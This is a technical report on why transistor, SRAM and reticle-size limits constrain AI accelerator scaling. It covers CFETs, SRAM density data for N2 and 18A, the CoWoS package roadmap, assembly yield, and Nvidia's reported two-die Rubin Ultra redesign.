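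The shortfall seems deliberate. According to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, A16 keeps N2P's gate density so that customers have less to redesign. A12 may therefore still gain some density. Backside power also makes manufacturing more complex, because the plant has to bond the wafer to a support, thin it from behind, and align new contacts with transistors that the bonding has slightly distorted. The total number of layers can rise by up to 20%.

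### Transistors on top of each other

Digital logic uses transistors in pairs, one n-type and one p-type, which switch on at opposite signals. Today the two sit side by side in a cell. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one above the other. Stacking them doesn't quite double density, because wires need space to reach the lower transistor. Koch and Patel put the density gain at about 1.5×, while SemiWiki, reporting on a TSMC presentation, gives a range of 1.5× to 2×. Even a 1.5× gain would equal four to six years of progress at the current roadmap's pace.

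Research on CFETs has moved quickly:

- In 2023, TSMC built CFETs at a gate pitch of 48 nm, the same as N3E's, as Liao, Yang and colleagues, in *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch*, describe. Earlier work had used looser pitches that would have wasted much of the benefit.
- In 2024, it connected an upper and a lower transistor into a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit.
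- At IEDM 2025, it presented SRAM and a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that engineers use to measure switching speed. Wong and colleagues write that TSMC had got much further than anyone expected.
- In June 2026, Samsung presented CFETs at a gate pitch of 42 nm, and Intel presented inverters at 45 nm with backside power.

A test circuit is still far from a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors. The manufacturer has to build the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, and make good contacts at the bottom of a stack twice as tall as before. No process on TSMC's roadmap through 2029 uses CFETs. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec studies their use at A7, two nodes after A14 in imec's sequence. At two years per node, A7 would arrive in about 2032, too late to affect accelerators sold before 2030.

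### Channels a few atoms thick

Two-dimensional materials would replace the silicon in the transistor's channel, the part through which current flows. The leading candidates are molybdenum disulfide for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type. They form layers only a few atoms thick, and electrons tunnel through them less easily than through silicon. Gates could then be shorter without causing leakage, which would allow a tighter gate pitch.

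At IEDM 2025, TSMC reported that reducing the effective thickness of the insulator between gate and channel from about 2 nm to 1 nm raised the current through its switched-on transistors two- to threefold. But the transistors still needed more than 100 millivolts to change the current tenfold near the switching point, while good silicon transistors need about 60. A transistor that switches less sharply must either run at a higher voltage or leak more when off.

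Manufacturing is further behind. Growing high-quality layers can take temperatures above 800 °C, so researchers often grow them elsewhere and then transfer them to the wafer, which can damage the layers. In June 2026, imec reported making both types of transistor with standard 300 mm wafer equipment, at contact pitches down to 50 nm. That is close to the spacing in current chips, but imec had not yet shown large, reliable circuits. Koch and Patel note that chipmakers had expected to need these materials in the 2030s, and that Intel's 6 nm silicon gate probably delays them further.

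### Can accelerators keep improving without much denser logic?

Density is no longer the main source of growth in compute per accelerator, so slower density gains need not slow that growth by much. At the historical rate of 36% a year, compute per accelerator would grow 3.4-fold in four years. Density would contribute a factor of about 1.4, and larger packages, more operations per transistor or faster clocks would have to contribute the remaining factor of 2.4.

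Larger packages could increase compute per accelerator even without denser transistors. TSMC (2026) plans a CoWoS package for 2028 with room for about ten large compute dies, compared with two in Rubin. About five times as much silicon would increase compute more than any density gain on the roadmap.

But adding silicon only partly substitutes for making it denser. Ten dies take up about five times as much of a wafer as two, so they cost roughly five times as much to make. They also need more power. TSMC claims that A12 will be up to 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P. Even with that full gain, ten A12 dies, each 1.44 times as dense as Rubin's, would use about three times as much power as Rubin to do 7.2 times as much work at the same clock speed.

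The effect of a cap also depends on what regulators count. If they count packages, a company can keep adding dies to each one for as long as it can pay for and cool them. If they count dies or total silicon area, growth has to come from higher density, faster clocks and more operations per transistor. With density gains alone, compute under such a cap would take seven to ten years to double.

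## Why has on-chip memory nearly stopped shrinking, and what does that cost an accelerator?

A new process increases the density of a whole chip by less than it increases the density of logic, largely because SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, has nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC's densest SRAM cell is the same size in its N2 process, which entered production in 2025, as in its 2020 process, N5. Logic became more than 1.6 times as dense over those five years.

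### The conflict between reading and writing

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, with each inverter's output connected to the other's input. One output is high and the other is low, and they stay that way while the power is on. In each inverter, a pull-up transistor connects the output to the supply voltage and a pull-down transistor connects it to ground. The other two transistors, the access transistors, connect the cell to a pair of wires called bitlines, which hundreds of cells share.

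To read the bit, the memory charges both bitlines to a high voltage and then switches on the access transistors. On the side storing a 0, current flows from the bitline through the access transistor and the pull-down transistor to ground, and the drop in that bitline's voltage reveals the bit. But the same current raises the voltage inside the cell, and if that voltage rises too far, the stored bit flips. The pull-down transistor therefore has to be strong compared with the access transistor.

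Writing, by contrast, is easier with a strong access transistor. A circuit pulls one bitline to ground, and the access transistor has to overpower the pull-up transistor holding the stored 1. According to an Intel paper quoted in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), weakening the access transistor relative to the pull-down makes reads safer but writes harder, and the best ratio lets both work at the lowest voltage.

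That ratio has to hold in every cell, but small transistors vary more relative to their size than large ones. Victor Moroz of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, told the 2024 IEDM conference that fin width varies with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm. According to Lammers, who reported on the talk, Moroz put the narrowest practical fin at about 5.5 nm because fins that come out thinner than about 3.5 nm may collapse.

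Variation between transistors is a much bigger problem for memory than for logic because memory has so many cells. TSMC's test array for N2 has about 268 million. If their variation follows a normal distribution, the most extreme cell will be nearly six standard deviations from the average. Spare rows can replace a few bad cells, but nearly all the rest have to work. In logic, a signal passes through many transistors, so fast and slow ones partly cancel out. Designers can also use larger transistors in logic where timing is tight, but making SRAM more tolerant of variation means enlarging every cell.

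SRAM also could not shrink by using fewer fins per cell, the method that gave N3 logic most of its extra density, because the densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor.

### Cell sizes, and the dispute over N2

The cell sizes in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) first showed how abruptly progress had stopped. TSMC's SRAM cell shrank 22% from N7 to N5, but only 5% from N5 to N3B, from 0.021 µm² to 0.0199 µm². When TSMC relaxed the process to make N3E, the cell went back to 0.021 µm². Most accelerators are only now reaching this plateau. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis expects all the main families to move to N3 in 2026.

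TSMC's N2 memory cell is no smaller than the previous node's, although the press reported a large improvement. TSMC's *Memory*, a page that summarizes its research, lists a cell of 0.021 µm², a density of 38.1 megabits (Mb) per mm² for a complete memory block, and an overall density gain of 1.1× over the previous node. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had put the cell at about 0.0175 µm² and the block density at 38 Mb/mm², citing a paper that TSMC was about to present at IEDM. But that paper did not give a cell size, according to Jones (2025) in *IEDM 2025*, a review of TSMC's presentation. TSMC published the size two months later, at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC).

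A simple calculation reconciles these figures. A memory block contains cells and the circuits that serve them, such as the decoders that select a row and the amplifiers that sense a bitline's voltage. Multiplying the area of a cell by the number of cells per mm² gives the share of the block that the cells take up. For N2,

0.021 µm² × 38.1 million per mm² = 0.80

The same calculation for N3E, using Tom's Hardware's density of 31.8 Mb/mm², gives a share of 0.67. If cells still took up only 0.67 of a block in N2, a density of 38 Mb/mm² would require a cell of 0.67 / 38, or about 0.0176 µm². The mistaken figure appears to come from assuming that the share stayed constant.

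The N3E density was WikiChip Fuse's estimate of 31.8 *mebibits* (33.3 million bits) per mm², which assumed a fixed overhead. TSMC states a gain of 1.1×, which IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports as 12%. These figures imply an N3E density of 34 to 35 Mb/mm² and a share of 0.71 to 0.73. Jones gives 25.0 Mb/mm² for N7, and Lammers reports 32 Mb/mm² for N5.

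| Process | Densest cell (µm²) | Block density (Mb/mm²) | Cells' share of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.027 | 25.0 | 0.68 |
| N5 | 0.021 | 32 | 0.67 |
| N3E | 0.021 | 34–35 (implied) | 0.71–0.73 |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 | 0.80 |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | 38.1 | 0.80 |

TSMC raised the share by connecting more cells to each bitline. When the memory reads one cell, all the others on the bitline leak a little current, and if there are too many, their combined leakage masks the signal. Fin transistors limited TSMC to 256 cells per bitline. Nanosheets leak less for the same useful current, so N2 allows 512, and each set of supporting circuits serves twice as many cells. The longer bitlines have more resistance and capacitance, which TSMC offset by placing some of the write circuits at the far end of the array.

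Shrinking the supporting circuits can add little more density, since eliminating all of them in N2 would raise it by only another factor of 1.25. Newer designs have not beaten the 2025 record of 38.1 Mb/mm². In June 2026, TSMC presented a 2 nm memory with 37.4 Mb/mm², listed in the VLSI Symposium's *Images and Captions* (2026), and *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* describes a similar density. Synopsys had already matched the record with fin transistors, but its memory ran at less than half the speed, so nanosheets have mainly made dense SRAM faster.

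Intel's and TSMC's densest SRAM blocks are equally dense. *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*, Nenni's repost of a press story, put 18A's SRAM density well below N2's and close to N3's. This mistake also came from assuming that cells take up a constant share of the block. Intel's cell shrank by 12% compared with its own fin-based design, but this only brought it level with TSMC's. Its faster, high-current cell shrank by 23%, to 0.023 µm². LaPedus also quotes Intel's finding that putting backside power connections inside a cell makes it significantly larger, so a technique that helps logic may do little for SRAM.

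TSMC's high-current cells, which use stronger transistors for fast memories, have hardly shrunk. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) summarizes measurements that the phone-chip designer MediaTek presented at ISSCC in February 2026. From N5 to N2, the area of logic fell by 40%, while the six-transistor high-current cell shrank by only 2%. In N3E, the cell was 1–2% larger than in N5.

An eight-transistor cell shrank by 18% from N5 to N2. Its two extra transistors, compared with a six-transistor cell, provide a separate path for reading, which avoids the conflict with writing. *A 350mV Single-Rail SRAM Using a Custom-Logic-Bitcell in 2nm-CMOS-Nanosheet Technology* (Trivedi, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents MediaTek's alternative, which uses ten transistors but fits more neatly into the standard layout of logic. It is 22–63% denser than the eight-transistor cell, but a complete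 block holds 21 Mb/mm², about half the density of TSMC's best six-transistor SRAM.

### When only part of a die shrinks

The density gain for a die with several kinds of circuit is

overall gain = 1 / (sum of each part's area share ÷ its own gain)

For TSMC's imaginary chip of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, a 1.6-fold gain in logic density alone works out at 1.23×. The next improvement is worth less, because logic now takes up only 38% of the smaller die, while SRAM takes up 37% and analog circuits 25%. A second 1.6-fold gain in logic density would yield only

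1 / (0.38 / 1.6 + 0.37 / 1 + 0.25 / 1) = 1.17

A third would yield 1.12×. However small the logic became, the chip could never be more than twice as dense as at the start.

WikiChip Fuse works through a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM and 60% in logic:

| Process | Total area (mm²) | SRAM area (mm²) | SRAM's share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 | 45 | 17.6% |
| N5 | 56 | 12.58 | 22.5% |
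| N3 | 44 | 12.58 | 28.6% |

The areas imply that N3 logic is only 1.38 times as dense as N5 logic. If it were 1.6 times as dense, TSMC's figure, the N3 chip would be about 40 mm², 32% of it SRAM. The example also leaves out the circuits around the memory cells. Four billion transistors make 667 million six-transistor cells, and at 0.021 µm² each, the cells alone would cover 14 mm².

The formula also gives an estimate of the SRAM improvement that TSMC expects in A14. The company's projected density gains over N2, 1.23× for logic and 1.2× for the mixed chip, imply that SRAM and analog circuits together become about 1.17 times as dense. That estimate is sensitive to rounding, but it suggests that SRAM could start shrinking again in 2028. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Rahul Thukral, a product management director at Synopsys, also says he expects smaller cells in the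 processes that follow the first 2 nm generation.

Accelerators probably lose less density to SRAM than TSMC's hypothetical mixed chip does. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on about the same area, while TSMC's density gains for the mixed chip, which Tom's Hardware lists as 1.3× from N5 to N3E and 1.04× from N3E to N3P, multiply to only about 1.35×. The difference would be partly explained if logic takes up a larger share of Rubin's die than of TSMC's mixed chip.

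The amount of memory in Blackwell also suggests that SRAM covers less than 30% of the accelerator. Each of its arithmetic blocks has 65,536 32-bit registers, or 256 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes), according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. Each also has up to 228 KiB of shared memory. Across the B200's 148 blocks, that is 587 million bits, which would take up at least 18 mm², or about 1% of the silicon, at N5's best density. The real area is larger because registers and other fast memories need much more area per bit, and the total leaves out the large cache that all the blocks share. But SRAM would have to cover 26 times that minimum to make up 30% of the accelerator.

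If an accelerator die were 80% logic, 10% SRAM and 10% analog circuits, a 1.6-fold gain in logic density would make the whole die 1.43 times as dense. SRAM would still slow the growth in transistor count, but less than TSMC's chip density figures suggest.

### Why SRAM affects utilization more than peak FLOP/s

Accelerators use SRAM to avoid repeatedly fetching the same numbers from HBM, which holds far more data but takes longer to reach and delivers data more slowly. Registers and shared memory sit beside the arithmetic circuits, while a larger cache serves the whole die.

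Suppose an accelerator multiplies two matrices by building up a b-by-b block of the result in on-chip memory. At each step, it loads b numbers from each input matrix and performs b² multiply-accumulates, or 2b² operations, so it does b operations per number loaded. The block holds b² numbers, so doubling the operations per number loaded requires four times as much on-chip memory.

Peak FLOP/s depends on the number of arithmetic circuits and their clock speed, not on the amount of on-chip memory. A designer can therefore raise a chip's peak rating by adding multipliers without adding SRAM, but the multipliers may then spend more of their time waiting for data.

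Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much FP8 work per cycle as Blackwell's, but the adjacent memory that holds their results has grown by only an eighth, from 512 columns to 576. Ibarra and colleagues write that the extra columns are for the scale factors that accompany short number formats. The sections of the result stored there therefore can't grow much, and the tensor cores need roughly twice as much input data per cycle to run at full speed.

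Rubin also has a new mode that programs can request to raise shared memory from the default 228 KiB per arithmetic block to 328 KiB. One likely benefit is that more data can be in transit from HBM at once. The amount that must be in transit to use the full bandwidth equals the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. If the delay were one microsecond, a GB200 GPU would need 8 megabytes in transit at 8 terabytes per second, and Rubin would need 22 megabytes at 22 terabytes per second. Ibarra and colleagues doubt that the delay is any shorter on Rubin.

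Rubin also has more arithmetic blocks than Blackwell, so its total shared memory is up to 2.2 times as large, again assuming that a GB200 GPU has 148 blocks. Its dense BF16 performance is only 1.6 times as high, so it has more shared memory per FLOP/s in that format. In FP8, performance is 3.5 times as high and shared memory per FLOP/s is 38% lower. Any loss of utilization is therefore most likely in lower-precision formats such as FP8, where Rubin's rated performance improved most.

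The chief executive of Eliyan, which designs links between dies, told Semiconductor Engineering that processors often reach only 20% utilization because of slow memory. Eliyan has a commercial interest in that argument, but NVIDIA also describes text generation as fundamentally limited by memory.

Denser SRAM would not remove that limit. The model in CoreWeave's test, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would fill about 70,000 mm² of N2's densest SRAM, or more than 80 dies of the largest size a scanner can print, so accelerators have to keep a model that large in HBM. SRAM matters more in training and in processing long prompts, where the accelerator can reuse each number many times.

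The slowdown also matters a great deal to companies whose designs depend on large amounts of on-chip memory, such as Cerebras, whose processor is the size of a whole wafer. For them, a new process adds computing power but little extra memory to hold the model. Other designers can partly compensate with software. The technology chief of Quadric, which licenses AI processor designs, points out that AI calculations are predictable enough for a compiler to schedule data transfers in advance, which reduces the need for caches.

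### Putting SRAM on another die

If SRAM no longer shrinks, there is little reason to make it in the most expensive process. An N3E cell is as large as an N5 cell, but an N3E wafer costs more. N2 fits 10–12% more SRAM on a wafer than N3E, so the cost per bit falls only if the wafer price rises by less than that. Jones estimates that N3 wafers cost less than $20,000 and thinks N2 wafers will cost less than the $30,000 others have reported, so the wafer price could still rise by much more than 10–12%.

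In 2022, AMD began selling processors with 3D V-Cache, a separate die of SRAM bonded to the processor die, which adds cache without making the processor die larger. AMD's MI300X accelerator stacks its compute dies on base dies that contain a large cache and the circuits for communicating with other chips. Ibarra and colleagues expect the stacking in Nvidia's Feynman generation to be similar.

The benefit depends on how much SRAM the original die contained. Moving all of it off TSMC's imaginary chip would let logic grow from 50% of the main die to 80%, a 1.6-fold increase, but would require at least 30% more silicon. For an accelerator die with only 10% SRAM, logic would grow from 80% to 90%, a 1.125-fold increase. In practice the gain would be smaller, because registers and shared memory must stay beside the arithmetic circuits. Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence, another chip-design software company,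 told Semiconductor Engineering that designers are considering keeping the caches closest to the processor on the leading-edge die and moving only the larger, slower ones.

Stacking therefore helps an accelerator more by adding memory than by freeing up space. A die of the maximum printable size, 858 mm², would hold at most 3.4 gigabytes of SRAM at N5's density. That is about 1% of Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM, but nearly 50 times as much as all the registers and shared memory in a B200.

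Stacking also makes cooling harder, since heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one. Putting the SRAM underneath helps, because it usually produces less heat per mm² than arithmetic circuits, and the hotter die is then next to the cooling hardware. Daryl Seitzer, a product manager at Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that packaging costs and heat currently restrict stacked SRAM to high-end chips. Accelerators already sell at prices that can cover the packaging costs.

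### Memory with fewer transistors

According to a workshop description in the VLSI Symposium's *2026 Technical Program* (2026), conventional SRAM is approaching physical and architectural limits. Several groups at the conference presented gain cells, which store a bit as electric charge and need only two or three transistors. The charge leaks, so most gain cells have to rewrite their data regularly.

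Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made a three-transistor memory cell that kept its data for more than 300 seconds at 85 °C. They estimate that a GPU's largest cache never needs to hold data that long in AI work, so a cache built from these cells would not have to refresh its data. They project that a 7 nm version could read a bit in 2.6 nanoseconds. Researchers from TSMC and several universities demonstrated a two-transistor cell that manufacturers could build in the wiring layers above the logic, where it would take up little or no silicon area.

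These are still laboratory devices. TSMC has also made a complete 4-megabit block of an alternative on-die memory, but its density was only 63.7 Mb/mm², about 1.7 times that of N2's SRAM. SemiAnalysis sees great potential in later versions, but TSMC did not indicate when the memory would be ready for products.

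## How large can an accelerator get when one exposure prints at most 858 mm²?

Logic density is rising slowly and SRAM is hardly shrinking, so the most direct way to give an accelerator more transistors is to use more silicon. Nvidia's dies are already nearly as large as a scanner can print, so the company has to put more of them into each package. So far it has used at most two per package, and it has reportedly dropped a four-die design planned for 2027.

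### Where the limit comes from

A scanner projects the pattern on a mask, also known as a reticle, onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. This reduction makes masks easier to produce, since their features can be four times as large as those on the chip. Standard masks are square plates about 152 mm across. Manufacturers keep the pattern within an area of 104 by 132 mm, which on the wafer becomes

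(104 / 4) × (132 / 4) = 26 × 33 mm = 858 mm²

A scanner lights a narrow strip of the mask at a time. The strip's image on the wafer is 26 mm long, and the scanner moves the mask and wafer in sync until that image has swept over 33 mm, which gives the 858 mm² limit. A longer strip would require larger optics, and a longer sweep would require a larger mask.

The newest scanners, called High-NA, halve the area one exposure can print. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 lets a scanner print features about 40% smaller. But masks for extreme ultraviolet light are mirrors, and if the scanner shrank the mask's pattern fourfold in both directions, the wider cone of light reaching the mask would overlap the cone reflected from it. High-NA scanners avoid the overlap by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction,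 so a mask of the same size covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

On any layer printed with High-NA lithography, a die larger than 429 mm² would need two exposures that line up almost perfectly. Smaller dies would avoid this, but an accelerator with as much silicon as Rubin would need four of them. Nvidia won't face either problem soon, because TSMC plans no High-NA process through 2029.

### Dies that stopped growing in 2017

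Nvidia reached the limit with the V100. The table gives approximate areas for the compute dies alone.

| Accelerator | Year | Compute dies | Area per die (mm²) | Share of 858 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 610 | 71% |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 815 | 95% |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 826 | 96% |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 814 | 95% |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 800 | 93% |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 800 | 93% |

From the V100 to the H100, dense 16-bit performance rose about eightfold on the same area of silicon. Blackwell then doubled the area. That doubling averages 8% growth a year over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, but Nvidia can double the area again only by adding more dies.

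Designers can still make more room for arithmetic on each die by moving other circuits off it. Rubin moves some of the circuits that communicate with other chips from its two large dies onto small separate ones (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that the circuits that communicate with HBM take up about 16% of Rubin's die area. Nvidia's Feynman generation will use custom HBM, in which the bottom die of each memory stack takes over part of this work. Marvell, a chip designer, claims that its own version frees about 60% of the area these circuits occupy. If Nvidia matched that, it would gain about 10% of each die (0.16 × 0.6). This one-time gain would equal roughly a year of density improvement at TSMC's current pace.

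### How CoWoS joins dies

CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") is named for its order of assembly. TSMC first uses thousands of tiny solder bumps to join tested dies and memory stacks to the connecting layer, called the interposer. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a stiff board whose coarser wiring leads to the circuit board.

The CoWoS methods differ in their interposers. CoWoS-S uses one piece of silicon, which allows very fine wiring. CoWoS-R uses organic material, which is cheaper and tolerates bending better but can't carry wires as fine. CoWoS-L, which is used for Nvidia's two-die accelerators, embeds small silicon bridges in an organic layer to provide the finest wiring only where neighboring dies need it.

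An interposer can be much larger than 858 mm² because its wiring is far coarser than a processor's, which makes it practical to join the patterns from several exposures. TSMC still measures interposers in reticles. Its April 2026 roadmap, converted to square millimeters, is as follows:

| Package | Production | Area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-reticle CoWoS | In production in 2026 | 4,700 |
| 14-reticle CoWoS | 2028 | 12,000 |
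| Larger CoWoS | 2029 | More than 12,000 |
| 40-reticle SoW-X, a system on a wafer | 2029 | 34,300 |

According to TSMC, the 14-reticle package will hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If each die is about 800 mm², the compute dies will take up two-thirds of the interposer.

Such a package would have five times as many compute dies as Rubin but only 2.5 times as many memory stacks, since Rubin has eight stacks for its two dies. Each stack would have to be twice as fast as Rubin's to supply each die with as much data. This is partly because memory stacks sit along the outer edges of the group of compute dies, and when the group doubles in width and length, its area quadruples while its perimeter only doubles. A large package may therefore deliver less than its peak rating suggests, particularly when generating text.

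### Warping, wasted area and lost dies

Silicon expands much less than organic materials when heated. Soldering heats the whole package, and as it cools, its layers shrink by different amounts, which makes the package bend. For the same curvature, the height difference between the center and the edges grows with the square of the width, so a package twice as wide bows four times as much. Some solder bumps may then fail to touch, while others may squash together and short.

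Rubin's package already needs more support than Blackwell's, which has only a metal lid to spread heat and keep it flat. Chu and colleagues describe a Rubin package with a two-part lid and an added stiffener. In June 2026, Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues*, reported rumors that the two-part lid had allowed too much warping in volume production and that Nvidia had switched to a single lid. Rubin still reached the market, and Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

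Larger packages are harder to keep flat. At a 2026 packaging conference, Intel showed a test package measuring 240 by 240 mm, equal in area to about 67 reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw it at Intel's booth and found it severely warped. At the same curvature, a package this wide would bow about 12 times as much as one 70 mm wide.

Intel's figure of 67 reticles can't be compared with TSMC's 40, because Intel counts the whole package and TSMC counts the interposer. Intel's method, EMIB-T, puts silicon bridges directly into the substrate instead of using an interposer. Intel has validated its densest version, with bumps about 36 micrometers apart, for commercial use on only two reticles of silicon. It aims to certify 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. Ahmad and colleagues still consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, and expect Google to use it for a future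 TPU.

EMIB-T has an advantage because its substrates come in rectangular panels, while TSMC makes interposers on round wafers, where large rectangles fit badly. A 300 mm wafer fits ten square interposers of 5.5 reticles each (in rows of three, four and three), which cover 67% of it. At 14 reticles, each square is about 110 mm wide and only three fit, covering 51%. An interposer 2.5 times as large therefore uses more than three times as much of a wafer.

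Assembly yield, the share of packages that work after assembly, also falls as the number of parts grows. Suppose that each die or memory stack attaches correctly with probability p, that failures are independent, and that one failure ruins the package. The yield for n parts is then p^n. Leaving out Rubin's small communication dies, this gives:

| Package | Parts | Yield if p = 99% | Yield if p = 99.9% |
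|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (2 dies, 8 stacks) | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| Four-die package (4 dies, 16 stacks) | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 14-reticle CoWoS (10 dies, 20 stacks) | 30 | 74% | 97% |

These probabilities are illustrative, as manufacturers rarely publish real ones. A failure also wastes more parts in a larger package. A bad joint can waste two good compute dies in a Rubin package, and ten in the 14-reticle package, along with 20 memory stacks. At p = 99%, the manufacturer would use 13.5 compute dies for every working ten-die package. In practice, p would probably be lower for the larger package because it warps more.

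Placing bumps closer together lets more data pass between dies but makes the problem worse. Ahmad and colleagues point out that below a spacing of about 25 micrometers, each bump contains so little solder that faulty connections become much more likely.

### The Rubin Ultra redesign

Nvidia announced an accelerator called Rubin Ultra at its GTC conference in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that each accelerator would have four reticle-sized dies, a terabyte of memory and a rating of 100 PFLOP/s in FP4, and would arrive in the second half of 2027. Nvidia rates the two-die Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s with sparsity, so the 100 is probably a sparse rating too, and the dense equivalent would be 70 PFLOP/s.

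A year later, at GTC 2026, Nvidia showed a tray for Rubin Ultra. *Kyber Rack* (heise online, 2026) still described four dies of 800 mm² each and 100 PFLOP/s. A lid hid the dies, but Shilov wrote in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* that the package looked rather small and speculated that Nvidia might have stacked them.

On April 1, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a story from Taiwan's Commercial Times that production planning for Rubin Ultra was based on two dies. Four dies would have required a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, with poor yield and high cost. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*, summarizes the same newspaper's reporting and adds that Nvidia would put two two-die packages on a board instead of one four-die package. This would halve compute per accelerator without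 changing compute per board.

At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had canceled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra over "manufacturing execution concerns." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* stresses that the news was unofficial and estimates that the dual-GPU version would be about half as powerful, with eight memory stacks instead of 16.

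Nvidia's public replies have not settled the matter. In early July, SemiAnalysis also reported that Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, had slipped to 2028 because of problems with a large circuit board. Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact," and gave no details. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that the statement could refer to the original roadmap or one Nvidia had already revised.

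On July 15, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay the company's next AI systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that he promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported Kyber delay. None of these replies specified how many dies Rubin Ultra will have.

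In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, and some with fewer than 16 stacks. The tests are consistent with a smaller package, but they are weak evidence for one because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* attributes them to a memory shortage.

The two-die version of Rubin Ultra is likely but unconfirmed. The Commercial Times and SemiAnalysis reported it separately, though both may have relied on the same suppliers for information. If they are right, Rubin Ultra's peak performance will be close to Rubin's, and the number of compute dies per accelerator will not increase before 2028. A four-die version would have doubled peak performance about a year after Rubin's launch.

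The cancellation would mean that Nvidia judged a four-die package too difficult or too expensive to make in large numbers in 2027, not that such a package is impossible. Eight reticles is about 1.5 times the size TSMC already produces and well below what it plans for 2028. Customers may also choose something smaller than the 14-reticle package, since TSMC's date indicates only when they will be able to order it.

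### Stacked dies and whole wafers

Stacking dies adds silicon without making the package wider. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, list hybrid bonding among Feynman's main innovations. This technique joins the copper pads of two dies without solder, so the connections can be much closer together. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of N2 stacks. Stacking two dies does not necessarily double the number of arithmetic circuits, because the lower die may hold mostly cache and communication circuits, as in AMD's MI300X.

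At the other extreme, Cerebras has sold processors the size of a wafer since 2019. Its third-generation processor, introduced in 2024, is a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon, equal in area to 54 full exposures or the compute dies of 29 Rubins. The scanner prints ordinary fields side by side, and TSMC adds wires across the narrow gaps where it would normally cut the wafer apart. No wafer is free of defects, so Cerebras divides the processor into hundreds of thousands of small cores, includes spares, and routes data around faulty cores.

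Cerebras has found large customers too, including OpenAI, which agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity. The reticle limit therefore doesn't prevent companies from making and selling much larger accelerators. But Cerebras avoids one of the main difficulties of a large CoWoS package, attaching dozens of HBM stacks, because it keeps its working data in SRAM on the wafer. TSMC's SoW-X instead joins separate dies on a wafer-sized layer. This lets TSMC test each die before assembly and combine processors with HBM, but it brings back the problems of assembly yield.

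### Growth per package and growth per mm²

Adding dies increases compute per accelerator without making the silicon any more productive. Rubin delivers 4 PFLOP/s in dense BF16 from about 1,600 mm² of compute dies, or 2.5 TFLOP/s per mm². Four of the same dies in one package would deliver 8 PFLOP/s from 3,200 mm², which is still 2.5 TFLOP/s per mm². The last two rows of this table are hypothetical packages of Rubin dies running at the same clock speed:

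| Accelerator | Compute dies | Total die area (mm²) | 16-bit, dense (PFLOP/s) | TFLOP/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 815 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1 | 814 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| GB200 | 2 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Rubin | 2 | 1,600 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Four Rubin dies | 4 | 3,200 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Ten Rubin dies | 10 | 8,000 | 20 | 2.5 |

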